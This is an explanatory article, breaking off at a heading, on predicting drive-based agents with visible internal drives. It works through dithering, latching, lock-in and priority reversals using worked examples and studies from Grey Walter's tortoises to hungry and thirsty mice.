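# Can an agent be predicted when all its drives are visible?

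## What is a drive-based agent, and what would it mean to predict one?

A drive-based agent is a robot, simulated animal or computer program that decides what to do by comparing internal variables such as hunger, thirst and fatigue. Each variable is a drive that pushes the agent towards one kind of behaviour, as hunger does towards eating. This decision process is called action selection. *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection* (Bryson, 2008) describes it as the continuing problem of what to do next, and uses drives to make simulated monkeys alternate between grooming and wandering. The term doesn't imply conscious choice, so it applies to simple programs as well as animals (Bryson, *Action Selection*, 2016).

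Nothing in a drive-based agent needs to be hidden. Its drives are numbers, the rules that change them may fit on a page, and a programmer can print every value at every step. Designers have still reported surprises from such agents since about 1950, and a small example makes it easier to see how they arise.

### An agent with hunger and thirst

Take an agent that has to keep itself fed and watered on a flat patch of ground. It has an energy store and a water store, each with a target of 100 units. The distance between a store and its target is the deficit, so an agent with 60 units of energy left has a hunger deficit of 40. The deficit alone is a poor guide to action, because food within reach is a better bet than food that might be anywhere. The agent therefore turns each deficit into an urgency, a number that also reflects what it perceives. One step of its life runs like this:

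1. Needs rise. Hunger goes up by 1 and thirst by 2.
2. The agent looks around. It gives food a signal strength *s* between 0 (none in view) and 1 (within reach), and does the same for water.
3. It computes two urgencies. Each is the deficit *d* multiplied by (1 + *s*).
4. It compares them. The drive with the higher urgency gets sole control of the body. In a tie, hunger gets it.
5. One behaviour runs. With hunger in control, the agent eats if food is within reach, which takes 10 off the deficit. If food is only in view, it walks towards it. Otherwise it walks straight ahead, turning right at obstacles. Thirst works the same way with water.
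6. The situation has now changed. The agent stands somewhere else, or the patch of food is smaller, and the loop starts again.

The comparison in step 4 is a winner-take-all rule: the losing drive has no influence on the behaviour at all, however close it came.

Suppose hunger starts at 40 and thirst at 34, with neither food nor water in view. Hunger is more urgent, so the agent looks for food. But hunger rises by 1 each step and thirst by 2. At the sixth step both are at 46 and the tie goes to hunger. At the seventh, hunger is at 47 and thirst at 48, so the agent starts looking for water. Now suppose a pool near the route comes into view at the third step, with a signal strength of 0.2. Hunger is at 43 and thirst at 40, but the urgency of thirst is 40 × 1.2 = 48. The agent therefore turns towards the pool, four steps before it would otherwise have started looking for water.

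Most published agents are larger but have much the same structure. *Action Selection Properties in a Software Simulated Agent* (Gershenson García, González Pérez and Negrete Martínez) describes a simulated robot with six internal states: hunger, thirst, fatigue, security, strength and lucidity. Most of its eleven behaviours require both an internal and an external condition. The robot eats only if it is hungry and food is in range, while hunger or thirst with nothing in view makes it explore. When it perceives something useful for more than one need, those needs compete, and the winner alone determines what it does. When hunger, thirst or fatigue gets very high, strength and lucidity start to fall, which shortens the robot's steps and the distance at which it can perceive things. A very thirsty robot therefore moves more slowly and perceives less, which makes water harder to find. The robot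 dies if its strength reaches zero.

### What an inspector can read

A drive is fully inspectable if an inspector can read its current value, the rule that updates it and the rule that selects among the drives. The hunger-and-thirst agent's drives meet this definition because the six steps above are more or less the whole program. The inspector still can't see three things.

One is the future environment. In the example, no variable or rule includes the pool until the agent perceives it, but the pool made the switch happen at the third step instead of the seventh.

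The inspector reads the numbers the agent holds, and sensor error can make those numbers wrong. If the camera registers a blue tarpaulin as water, an inspector who sees the signal strength will correctly predict that the agent walks over to it, but wrongly predict that its thirst then falls. In a physical robot, sensor error also affects the drives themselves, because a battery gauge can be off by a few per cent.

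The inspector also has to work out where many steps lead, which is different from reading the rule. To know step 1,000, the inspector has to run the loop a thousand times or find a shortcut. Each pass depends on what the agent perceives, which depends on where all the earlier passes left it.

### Four things one might want to predict

"Predictable" is a vague word for an agent like this. Someone who uses it could be asking any of these:

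1. Which action comes next?
2. In what order will the agent serve its drives?
3. What share of its time will each drive get in the long run?
4. Will the agent ever reach some forbidden state, such as a thirst of 100?

An inspector can predict the small agent's next action by multiplying each deficit by its signal strength and comparing the two resulting urgencies. The exception is when the urgencies are so close that the display rounds them to the same whole number. If both appear as 46, the inspector can't tell which is higher, although the unrounded values the agent uses may differ.

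The order in which the agent serves its drives depends on a series of such comparisons. If the forecast gets one wrong, it can place the agent among the berries when the agent is actually at the pool. The agent then perceives different things than the forecast assumed, so later comparisons start from different numbers. In some systems such an error dies out, and in others it grows until the forecast is worthless, which mathematicians call chaos. The order also affects the agent's welfare. The agent can go back and forth between food and water without getting enough of either (dithering), or stay with one need while the other becomes dangerous (lock-in).

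Long-run shares can be much easier to predict, even though they cover more steps. Over *N* steps hunger rises by *N* units, and each mouthful removes 10. As long as hunger stays between 0 and 100 and no mouthful goes to waste, the number of mouthfuls can't differ from *N*/10 by more than 10. So in the long run the agent spends a tenth of its steps eating and, by the same calculation, a fifth of them drinking, whatever the order. It spends the other seven-tenths walking, but how much of the walking serves hunger and how much serves thirst can't be calculated this way, because it depends on where the food and water are.

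Predicting whether the agent can reach the forbidden state, a thirst of 100, requires a different kind of answer. At a thirst of 48, the agent has 26 steps to get to water before it reaches 100, and a guarantee that it will survive has to hold for every position it might be in when it gets thirsty. A single run in which thirst reaches 100 disproves the guarantee, but even a million safe runs don't prove it unless somebody can show that they cover every case. A proof of safety doesn't have to include a prediction of what the agent does next. If the agent always starts looking for water before thirst reaches 60, and always gets to it within 20 steps, an inspector can rule out a thirst of 100 without predicting when the agent will eat.

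### Tortoises, needles and vehicles

William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, encountered the puzzle with Elmer and Elsie, two wheeled robots with shells that he called tortoises. He showed them to the press in December 1949 and described them in Scientific American the following May. *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) lists two receptors (a photocell and a touch switch), two nerve cells (radio valves) and two effectors (a driving motor and a steering motor). In the dark, the tortoise drove at half speed while the steering turned continuously, so it looped around the room and the photocell scanned the horizon. Moderate light stopped the steering and put the drive at full speed, and the tortoise headed for the lamp. Very bright light started the steering again at half speed, and the tortoise veered away. A knock on the shell turned the amplifier into an oscillator, which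 made the tortoise alternate between pushing and turning. It did not respond to light until it was clear of the obstacle.

The tortoises also had something like hunger, though nobody had wired in a hunger variable. As the battery ran down, the amplifiers lost gain, so a lamp that repelled a freshly charged tortoise stopped repelling it. Walter put such a lamp in a hutch with a charger. Holland (2003), in *The first biologically inspired robots*, considers this recharging scheme sound in principle but knows of no record that the full cycle ever worked. The lamp set fire to the first hutch, and the replacement hutch never had a charging system.

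Walter had wanted unpredictability from the start. His list of lifelike attributes for the model included "free-will in the sense of unpredictability", and to demonstrate it he placed a tortoise at equal distances from two equal lights. It did not get stuck between them, because the rotating photocell always detected one light before the other. Soler-Adillon and Penny (2014), in *Self-organization and novelty*, quote him calling the tortoises' behaviour "remarkably unpredictable", and report that their behaviour in front of a mirror, and with each other, surprised him. He had designed the circuit himself, so his surprise can't have come from ignorance of the parts.

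Some of the tortoises' unpredictability was probably due to unreliable hardware. Holland went through the surviving film and found that one tortoise's obstacle response didn't work. He also could not explain a long run in the two-lights photograph, because for half of it there seems to be no light in the right place to attract the tortoise. He had the original circuit diagram but not a full account of the room.

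The homeostat, built in the same years by the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, is a clearer example of the problem. It had four linked units, each with a needle that the other units could push. When a needle swung more than 45 degrees from its resting position, the unit's circuitry switched at random to another setting, and kept switching until the needle stayed in range. In Time's *The Thinking Machine*, Ashby contrasts the homeostat with calculating machines, which follow orders in "complicated but predetermined ways".

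In one run that Ashby (1952) describes in *Design for a Brain*, three units formed a ring. Unit 1 pushed unit 2 in its own direction, unit 2 did the same to unit 3, and unit 3 pushed back against unit 1, which kept the ring stable. Ashby then reversed the link from 2 to 3 by hand. Disturbances now grew, and the units' needles ran out of range. The link from 1 to 2, the only one that could reset itself, kept changing until the ring was stable again, and by then it had reversed too. An observer could have predicted this reversal, because a ring damps disturbances only if an odd number of its links oppose the movement they receive. Ashby's change had left two such links, so the link from 1 to 2 had to become the third. But the observer could not have predicted how many jumps it would take.

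The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg gave the best-known statement of the puzzle in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments about simple wheeled machines whose behaviour looks like aggression, love or foresight. His "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention" is that guessing a machine's internal structure from its behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that produces the behaviour, according to the notes to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a simulator of these machines. Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015) quotes his remark that people who try tend to overestimate the machine's complexity. Walter had noticed something similar with only two elements, which he counted seven ways of relating. An observer could identify four of these by watching, but had to interfere with the machine to tell the other three apart.

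Braitenberg's law concerns an outside observer who sees behaviour and has to infer the mechanism. Full inspection removes that difficulty. An inspector of the hunger-and-thirst agent already knows the mechanism and has to predict the behaviour, and the law doesn't cover how hard that is. Walter's surprise at the mirror is better evidence on that question, because he was reasoning from mechanism to behaviour.

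### Surprise as a test of emergence

Researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike behaviour in machines and simulations, call this kind of behaviour emergent. By the late 1990s they were using the word so freely that *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, 1999) proposed a test with three conditions. First, a designer has built the system by specifying local interactions between its components in one language. Second, an observer who is fully aware of the design describes the running system's overall behaviour in a different language. Third, the causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised. The test is specifically for inspectable systems, because an observer who must know the design can't count surprises that come from hidden parts.

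One of their examples is Langton's ant, a simulated insect on a grid of black and white cells. On a black cell it paints the cell white and turns left; on a white cell it paints the cell black and turns right. Over tens of thousands of moves, the ant ends up building a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction. Nothing in the two rules suggests this, so the highway passes their test. The case closest to a drive-based agent, a wall-following robot designed by Luc Steels, fails it. Steels had given the robot two behaviours, seeking walls and avoiding obstacles, and he called the wall-following emergent because no part of the robot sensed or used its distance from the wall. Ronald and colleagues reply that anyone who knows about the two behaviours can readily deduce the wall-following.

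The obvious objection is that surprise depends on the observer. Ronald and colleagues give the best example themselves. Simulated birds that follow three steering rules fly in convincing flocks, and in 1987 this was a clear case of emergence. They accept that by 1999 computer graphics had made the technique so familiar that one could say the same program no longer passed the test. Bonabeau and Dessalles (1997), in *Detection and emergence*, had already included the observer in their definition by treating emergence as a case of detection. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, don't regard this dependence as a flaw. They grant that people are easily surprised, but say what matters is how quickly the surprise wears off once the observer tries to connect the rules with the behaviour. Emergence can fade altogether with experience, perhaps years of it.

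That is a reasonable defence of the test as a test of understanding, but it doesn't make the test a good measure of predictability, because surprise and unpredictability can each occur without the other. Langton's ant surprises people, yet anyone who runs its rules from the same starting grid gets the same highway every time. An agent that flips a fair coin to choose between food and water surprises nobody, even though its next choice can't be predicted. A stricter definition tries to avoid relying on an observer by calling behaviour emergent only if simulation is the only way to derive it.

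A more modest repair comes from Peter Cariani, a theorist of emergence whom Ronald and colleagues cite. Cariani defines emergence as a departure from the observer's model of the system. Ronald and colleagues infer that a researcher who takes this view would want to write down their expectations before the run. For the hunger-and-thirst agent, that could be a list of the next ten switches or a statement that thirst will stay below 100. Such a forecast is right or wrong however anyone feels about the result. Its accuracy still depends on the forecaster and their tools, and a person watching two gauges will do worse than a computer that runs the whole loop forward.

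## Why do agents dither, and how does the cure cause lock-in?

Switching from one drive to another usually takes time or effort, most often a walk. A winner-take-all rule that only compares deficits ignores this, which is enough to make an agent dither. We can see how in the hunger-and-thirst agent, using simpler numbers than before. Food and water lie ten steps apart, and perception plays no part, so each drive's urgency is its deficit. Hunger and thirst each rise by 1 at every step. A bite or a drink takes one step and removes 6 from the matching deficit, and the agent dies if either deficit reaches 100.

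Suppose the agent starts at the food with hunger at 80 and thirst at 75, and attends to the larger deficit after every bite or drink. One bite lowers hunger to 75 while thirst rises to 76, so the agent leaves for the water. It arrives with hunger at 85 and thirst at 86. One drink lowers thirst to 81, but hunger is now at 86, so the agent walks back to the food. It arrives with hunger at 96 and thirst at 91, having taken 22 steps to get one bite and one drink. It dies of thirst on its second trip to the water.

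The walking kills the agent, but it doesn't affect the agent's comparison of its two deficits, because ten steps add 10 to both and leave the difference unchanged. A single bite shifts the difference by 6, so once the deficits are less than 6 apart, every visit ends after one bite. If they are exactly 6 apart, the first bite produces a tie, and the agent takes a second bite if the tie-break favours staying.

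With *n* bites and *n* drinks per round trip, a round takes 20 + 2*n* steps. Each deficit rises by that amount and falls by 6*n*, for a net change of 20 − 4*n*. With one bite or drink per visit, both deficits grow by 16 each round, and with two they grow by 12, so in either case they grow without limit. With five, the net change is zero. From the same start, the agent leaves the food with hunger at 55 and reaches the pool with thirst at 90. After 30 steps it is back at the food with hunger at 80 and thirst at 75, its starting values.

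A longer stay lowers hunger further, but thirst keeps rising. The agent needs 16 bites to get rid of its hunger. Its thirst is then at 91, and reaches 100 when the agent is one step from the pool. The longest stay it can survive on this visit is 14 bites. So a workable rule needs both a minimum and a maximum stay, and a rule about hunger alone can't set the maximum because it depends on thirst.

Each decision a dithering agent makes looks sensible, because the agent always heads for the larger deficit. The loss shows up only over a full round trip.

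### Two robots in danger

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot, A, that dithered in a laboratory. A had to drive to a goal without entering a virtual hole. A second robot, H, stood in for a human. H couldn't detect the hole and drove straight at it, but it turned aside when anything got in its way, so A could save it by blocking its path. Every half second, a simulator ran about 30 of A's possible next moves ten seconds ahead and scored the danger to both robots. A written rule then chose among the moves. If H was equally safe whatever A did, A took a move that was safe for itself. Otherwise it took a move that left H in the least danger. The scores combined an attraction towards the goal with a stronger attraction towards any robot in danger, so A worked much like an agent with two drives.

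When H was the only other robot, A rescued it in every run. The team then added a third robot, H2, at the same distance from the hole, to give A a dilemma. In 33 runs, A saved one robot 16 times, both robots 3 times and neither robot 14 times. Winfield writes in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) that A clearly had time to save one, and that the team found the problem by studying the videos. A would start towards one robot, detect the other almost immediately and turn towards that one instead. This lost enough time for both robots to reach the hole.

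The designers had written the rule themselves, and they ran it on a laptop partly so that they could log its data. A dithered because it started afresh every half second and kept no record of the rescue it had begun. Starting afresh kept errors from building up, since the simulator assumed that H would continue in a straight line at the same speed, which was never quite true.

Luck played a large part in the 19 runs in which A saved somebody. The robots never started from exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so in some runs the simulator detected danger to one of them first, and A got to it in time. Somebody who knew the rule and the planned starting positions could have predicted a near-tie, but not which runs would end well. Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a tie-breaking rule because they thought ethicists should decide whom to save, and because they wanted to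 see what would happen in a balanced dilemma.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the scenario on a five-by-five grid so that they could check the rule with a model checker (a program that examines every possible run of a system). They proved that the robot always reached its goal. They couldn't prove that no human ever fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human. But they did prove that if the robot registered a human in danger and had a clear path to them, that human never fell in.

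They hadn't necessarily expected this last result to hold when both humans set off at once. It held because the robot's first move always took it to the same corner, and from there the hole blocked the way to the second human, so the robot never had two possible rescues to choose between. It could also reach any square in a single move, so it couldn't lose time by turning round halfway. The proof is sound for the grid, but the grid leaves out the travel time that made dithering a problem for A.

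### Latching and flexible latching

The usual cure for dithering is latching, in which the drive in control keeps control until some condition is met, even if a rival becomes slightly more urgent. A rule that kept the food-and-water agent eating for five bites would be a latch. Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010), in *Flexible latching*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of latching. Their colleague Hagen Lehmann had noticed the problem in a model of primate social life, where ordinary latching seemed wrong for primates.

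Their simulated agents have four behaviours. Eating and drinking share the highest priority, grooming another agent comes next, and exploring is what an agent does when nothing else needs attention. The whole priority plan takes up little more than twenty lines of code, which Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2008), in *Improved Animal-Like Maintenance of Homeostatic Goals via Flexible Latching*, print in full. Each behaviour has an energy store *E*, so a low *E* means a large deficit. Three thresholds govern each store: a lower one, δ, an upper one, φ, and a middle one, ψ, somewhere between them. The agent repeats this loop:

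1. Every store loses 0.1.
2. If a store is below δ, its drive becomes active.
3. The active drive with the highest priority gets control. Between eating and drinking, the order is random.
4. The agent moves towards what it needs. If it is already there, it eats, drinks or grooms, which adds 1.1 to the store.
5. The agent checks whether to release the drive. Without a latch, it does so as soon as *E* is back at δ. With a strict latch, it waits until *E* reaches φ. With a flexible latch, it also waits for φ, but an interruption releases the drive early if *E* is already above ψ.

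An interruption can occur when the agent loses whatever it was using, for example when a grooming partner walks off or a food source runs out. It can also occur when a higher-priority drive becomes active.

A latch gives the agent a small memory, so predicting what it will do next requires knowing whether the latch is on, as well as its food store and thresholds. Suppose δ is 200 and φ is 300, and two agents each have 250 units in their food store. One was recently below 200 and is still filling up, so it keeps eating. The other reached 300 some time ago and its store is now falling, so it explores.

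Five identical agents lived in a square world of 600 by 600 pixels that wrapped around at the edges, and moved 2 pixels per step. In the first set of experiments, the sources lay as far apart as possible, and the experimenters set how often to interrupt each behaviour. After an interruption, the agent had to go to a different source. Each condition had 15 trials of 5,000 steps. The score counts the steps an agent spent eating, drinking, grooming or exploring, but not those it spent travelling to a source.

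Agents without a latch scored 886 out of 5,000. They ate and drank just enough to stay alive and never groomed or explored. A latch of 10 units (the gap between δ and φ) raised the score only to 903, probably because the longest journey in this world uses up 21.2 units. A latch of 50 raised it to 2,824 and a latch of 100 to 3,498. As with the five bites, a visit has to bring in more than the travelling uses up.

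Interruptions change the picture. These are the scores with a latch of 100, where the flexible version reconsiders its priorities at every interruption (ψ equal to δ):

| Interruptions per behaviour | Strict latch | Flexible latch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,498 | 3,498 |
| 1 | 2,627 | 3,195 |
| 3 | 1,493 | 2,906 |
| 5 | 1,028 | 2,666 |

With five interruptions, the strict latch does only slightly better than no latch because of lock-in. An agent that has almost finished grooming when its partner leaves will set off after another partner, although it could do something more useful instead. Rohlfshagen and Bryson give the example of an agent that spends five minutes pursuing a partner for five seconds of grooming.

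Lock-in can also be fatal. Another experiment used lower values of δ (40) and φ (45), so that survival was no longer certain. With two interruptions, the death figure was 4,551 for agents with a strict latch and 861 for those with a flexible latch. The figure is apparently the number of time steps spent dead, out of 5,000. The strict-latch result would fit agents that never ate, since a store of 40 runs out after 400 steps.

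The flexible latch lets the agent reconsider only when something interrupts it, so a thirsty agent that eats undisturbed goes on eating. Rohlfshagen and Bryson therefore also let eating and drinking interrupt each other when the neglected store fell to 20. This cut the death figure from 861 to 417 with two interruptions, and from 1,143 to 472 with three. With one interruption the figure rose from 0 to 60, perhaps because the emergency rule brings back a little of the dithering. The improvements are only weakly significant, but they are consistent with the 14-bite limit in the worked example, where how long the agent can safely keep serving one need depends on the state of the other.

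A second world, with scattered sources that ran out as the agents used them, gave a similar result for large latches. With a latch of 100, the flexible version scored 2,697 and the strict version 2,131. Flexibility made no significant difference with a latch of 10. Rohlfshagen and Bryson warn that reconsidering at every interruption may no longer be the best policy if interruptions are more frequent or latches smaller, since persistence then matters more. Because each additional drive can cause interruptions, they recommend that an agent have only a few high-level drives that compete in this way.

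### A robot with a model of the basal ganglia

A latch switches persistence on and off at fixed thresholds, but feedback can produce it gradually, by making an action more urgent once the agent has started it. Girard, Cuzin and colleagues (2003), in *A basal ganglia inspired model of action selection*, tested this on a Lego robot. The basal ganglia are structures deep in the vertebrate brain that may resolve conflicts between actions. In the model, their output holds back every action by default, and an action is selected by releasing it. A feedback loop then makes the selected action more urgent. Another circuit dampens the whole system to keep a selected action from reinforcing itself endlessly.

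The robot had to survive on a floor measuring 2 by 1.6 metres. It took in "potential energy" on dark tiles and converted it into usable energy on bright ones. Without reloading, it would run out of energy in less than nine minutes. It chose among wandering, avoiding obstacles and the two kinds of reloading, using the basal ganglia model in one condition and a plain winner-take-all rule in the other.

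Both versions survived for more than an hour in every run, nine runs with the model and ten with winner-take-all. The winner-take-all robot ate about 41 meals an hour, against 29 for the robot with the model, whose typical meal lasted about 1.8 times as long. Median energy levels were almost the same. So frequent switching isn't necessarily harmful, and whether it counts as dithering depends on how much the agent loses with each switch. Girard and colleagues point out that an animal feeding in a dangerous place should stop regularly to look for predators.

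Persistence helped when they let the robots rest, which used half as much energy. The robot with the model rested for more than three times as long at a stretch and drew about a fifth less potential energy from the floor. It also kept its store of potential energy above 95 per cent for more than 45 per cent of the time. When they added a need for grooming, which had no effect on energy, the winner-take-all robot switched back and forth between grooming and feeding on a dark tile. With the model, they could adjust the strength of the feedback to lengthen or shorten each bout.

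They had to set the weights by hand, though, and the weights for wandering and avoiding obstacles also differed between the two versions, so persistence may not explain the whole difference. The feedback also created a danger of lock-in. If the robot began reloading on a tile that wasn't dark, it gained nothing, but the feedback could keep it reloading until it "died". Girard and colleagues prevented this by multiplying the darkness of the tile by the lack of potential energy. If either factor is zero, so is the product, and only the feedback is left to keep the robot reloading.

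### Persistence and lock-in from one equation

In these designs, persistence is an extra part that somebody adds to a comparison of drives. In an attractor model it comes from the same equation that makes the choice. An attractor is a state towards which a system moves and in which it then settles, as a ball settles at the bottom of a valley. Jimenez-Rodriguez, Prescott and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for resolving motivational conflict via attractor dynamics*, describe an agent's current motivation as the position ρ of such a ball. Let 0 stand for eating and 1 for drinking, and let *a* and *b* be the urgencies of hunger and thirst. The height of the landscape at each position is then

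*V*(ρ) = ρ²(1 − ρ)² + *a*ρ² + *b*(1 − ρ)²

The ball rolls downhill, and random noise pushes it about. The first term makes two valleys, at 0 and 1, with a hump between them. The second term raises the landscape more at points further from the eating end, so a hungrier agent has a relatively deeper valley there. The third term does the same for drinking. The agent's behavior depends on which valley the ball is in, and the urgencies affect this only by changing the shape of the landscape.

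That is enough to make the agent persist. If thirst becomes slightly more urgent than hunger while the ball is in the eating valley, the drinking valley becomes the deeper one, but the hump keeps the ball where it is until noise eventually carries it across. The expected waiting time grows exponentially with the height of the hump divided by the variance of the noise, so a modestly higher hump or modestly less noise can turn frequent switching into almost none.

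Without noise, the ball can leave the eating valley only when the valley disappears. Suppose the agent isn't hungry, so *a* = 0. Differentiating *V* shows that the bottom of the eating valley and the top of the hump are the two solutions of 2ρ² − ρ + *b* = 0, which exist only while *b* is less than 1/8. An agent that started out eating therefore keeps eating at a thirst of 0.12, even with no hunger, and switches to drinking once thirst passes 0.125. If hunger is 0.05, the same calculation gives a switching point of about 0.14. This is lock-in, and it happens even though the equation contains no rule for continuing the current activity.

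The equation also produces dithering. If both urgencies are equal and increase together, the hump gets lower, and at *a* = *b* = 1/4 the two valleys merge into one halfway between eating and drinking. (The condition given by Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues would put the merger at 1/2, but the curvature at the midpoint is 4*a* − 1, which turns positive at 1/4.) The ball now settles where the agent is equally inclined to eat and drink. An agent in this model therefore loses its persistence when both needs are severe, which is when delay is most harmful.

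Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues simulated an agent that needed warmth and food, with the food in a cold part of the arena. The agent set off for the food and turned back several times before it was hungry enough to complete the trip. For part of the run, the two valleys had merged. When the researchers increased the noise, the agent's motivation sometimes changed although its behaviour did not, so an observer watching only its movements would have missed the change.

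Rosado, Amil and colleagues (2022), in *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration*, built a more brain-like version. Allostasis means adjusting several internal variables together to suit the demands and opportunities of the surroundings. Their model has two pools of simulated neurons, one for warmth and one for water. A deficit in either need excites its pool, and the pools inhibit each other, so the more active one suppresses the other. The agent had to keep warm and find water while the warm part of its world shrank, and over 50 runs it neglected neither need.

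It did have a mild form of lock-in, however. After the agent met a need, the pool for that need stayed active for a while and kept suppressing the other pool. Rosado and colleagues then added a reset that inhibited both pools whenever the agent satisfied a need, so that the next contest started from a more even position. In another 50 runs, the agent kept both variables closer to their targets and treated the two needs more evenly. The inhibition that makes one drive win cleanly had been slowing the switch to the next drive. It is unclear how far this applies to larger agents, since the model had only two needs and Rosado and colleagues arbitrarily chose how fast those needs changed.

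### Hungry and thirsty mice

Real animals face the same conflict, and experimenters can control how hungry and thirsty they are. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, restricted the food and water of mice, then let them choose freely between the two. They held each mouse's head in place, equally far from a spout of liquid food and a spout of water. When a particular smell signalled that a reward was available, the mouse got a small drop from whichever spout it licked first. It could make this choice hundreds of times, until it no longer wanted either. The main data come from 15 mice in 22 sessions.

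Richman and colleagues found that mice made long runs of the same choice and then switched suddenly. This matched none of the three strategies the researchers had considered, which were to satisfy one need completely before turning to the other, to serve the greater need until the two were equal and then alternate regularly (roughly what the dithering agent does), and to choose at random each time. The lengths of the runs fitted a process in which each choice has a constant chance of about 6 per cent of being the last in its run, which makes an average run of about 16 choices. In such a process, the length of the current run does not help predict when it will end.

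The greater a mouse's measured thirst was relative to its hunger, the more often it chose water, and the relationship was close to linear. But the previous choice predicted the next one significantly better than both needs together. When the needs were roughly in balance, mice repeated their last choice more than 90 per cent of the time. Even when the other need was much greater, they generally repeated it more than 80 per cent of the time.

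The previous choice is still a poor predictor of switching. A forecaster who always bets on a repeat will be right more than nine times out of ten when the needs are balanced, but wrong at every switch. The needs indicate when a switch is more likely, but not which choice will break the run.

Richman and colleagues defined a mouse's thirst at any moment as the number of water rewards it would still collect before the end of the session, and they defined hunger in the same way. These measures used information that wasn't available until the session ended, and they still predicted less well than the mouse's last choice, which strengthens the result. But future consumption isn't a direct measure of the body's deficits or of the activity of the neurons that detect them, and a better measure might have predicted more.

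To test the effect of thirst more directly, the team used light to activate neurons that make a mouse thirsty, for ten seconds at a time. The same stimulation sometimes made hungry mice switch from food to water and sometimes didn't. When they switched, they kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

Brain recordings gave a better indication of when a mouse would switch. In seven mice, about a fifth of the recorded neurons carried information about the next choice in the second before the smell arrived, when the mouse couldn't know that a choice was coming. Their combined activity predicted the choice well during a run. Just before a switch, it became less clear and lay closer to the midpoint between the patterns for food and water. This closeness to the midpoint predicted switches better than chance.

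They explain all this with a landscape much like the one above, with wells for food, water and all other needs. Hunger and thirst deepen their own wells, and slope and noise move the state of the brain among the wells. With too much noise, the simulated mouse switches constantly. With too little, it gets stuck. They fitted the model to the choices alone, and it then reproduced how brain activity changed around a switch. It also predicted that a mouse would be more likely to switch after a longer wait, even if its needs had not changed. The data showed this pattern, though with a good deal of scatter.

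The mice's measured needs predicted how they divided their choices between food and water, but not when they switched. Hunger and thirst set the shape of the landscape, but predicting a switch also requires the position of the ball and the next few pushes from the noise. In a mouse, the noise is all the fast brain activity that the model leaves out. In a simulated agent, the position is one more variable to read, and the noise comes from a random-number generator. An inspector who can read both, including the generator's internal state, can run the agent forward to its next switch, but exact readings of hunger and thirst alone aren't enough.

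## How can priorities reverse when no rule has changed?

In the mouse model, noise determines when a switch happens, but an agent with no noise can also switch abruptly, and its new choice may look senseless. In a priority reversal, a different drive takes control even though no rule or weight has changed. This can happen because one urgency grows faster than another, because a good opportunity outweighs a larger need, or because two strong drives inhibit each other so much that a weak one takes over.

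### Urgency curves that cross

An agent might have two drives, A and B, whose deficits run from 0 to 1. A's urgency is 2*x* and B's is 4*x*², where *x* is the drive's own deficit. When both deficits are 0.4, A's urgency is 0.8 and B's is 0.64, so A has control. When both rise to 0.6, the same formulas give A an urgency of 1.2 and B an urgency of 1.44, so B has control.

A designer might well want a curve like B's, because some unmet needs, such as cooling, do little harm until late and then quickly become deadly. Squaring the deficit keeps the urgency of such a need low at first and raises it steeply later.

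An inspector who has both formulas can foresee the reversal before the agent takes a step. The urgencies are equal when 2*x* = 4*x*², at *x* = 0.5. If both deficits start at 0.4 and rise by 0.01 per step, the drives tie at the tenth step and B takes over at the eleventh. An inspector who sees only the current urgencies may miss the reversal, because A's lead over B widens as the deficits rise from 0 to 0.25, and anyone who extends that trend will expect A to stay in control.

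When the deficits differ, B wins if its deficit is larger than the square root of half of A's deficit. With A's deficit at 0.6, that threshold is about 0.548, so B wins at 0.55 although A has the larger deficit. The inspector has to forecast both deficits, including the drop each time the agent satisfies a need. Close to the crossing, every drop can switch control back, so an agent without a latch will keep switching between A and B.

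Priorities can also reverse when each drive's urgency rises linearly with its deficit. If A's urgency is twice its deficit and B's is three times its deficit, then deficits of 0.4 and 0.25 give urgencies of 0.8 and 0.75, so A comes first. Increasing both deficits by 0.1 raises the urgencies to 1.0 and 1.05, so B comes first. Similarly, a sleep drive whose urgency rises with time will eventually overtake a drive whose urgency stays constant.

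### A small need and a good opportunity

The hunger-and-thirst agent turned towards a pool while hunger was still its larger deficit, because its urgencies also depended on what it perceived. McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, used a rule of this kind for robots that had to alternate between working and refuelling:

urgency = deficit × cue

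The cue is a number for how available a resource seems, which the robot computes from its sensor readings. Urgency is the deficit multiplied by the cue. If the fuel deficit is 0.9 but no charger is in view, the cue and the urgency are both 0, so the robot will choose work over refuelling even with a work deficit of 0.1 and any work cue above zero. McFarland and Spier avoided this problem by keeping every cue a little above zero, as if there were always a charger somewhere.

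Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, gets round the problem by adding 1 to the cue, as the hunger-and-thirst agent does:

urgency = (target − current level) × (1 + cue)

(Khan also divides by the largest possible deficit, but sets that to 1.) The agents are simulated animals that need energy, which they get by eating, and social contact, which they get by touching one another. The target is 0.7 for energy and 0.8 for social contact.

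Suppose an agent's energy is at 0.4 and its social contact is at 0.6, leaving deficits of 0.3 and 0.2. With nothing in view, the agent looks for food. Then another agent appears, with a cue of 0.8. The urgency of contact rises to 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36 while that of hunger stays at 0.3, so the agent moves toward the other agent, although its hunger deficit is still 1.5 times its social deficit.

The inspector can calculate in advance how strong a cue must be to reverse the priorities. Setting 0.2 × (1 + cue) equal to 0.3 gives a cue of 0.5, so any stronger cue reverses them. If cues can't exceed 1, no cue can make a need outrank another that is more than twice as large. The inspector can't use the formula to predict when a reversal will happen, because the other agents wander at random when they find nothing they need.

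Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, accept that the cue-and-deficit rule can keep a robot supplied with two resources, but object that the rule reacts only to the present and ignores what the robot loses by switching between them, as the dithering food-and-water agent did.

### Targets that move

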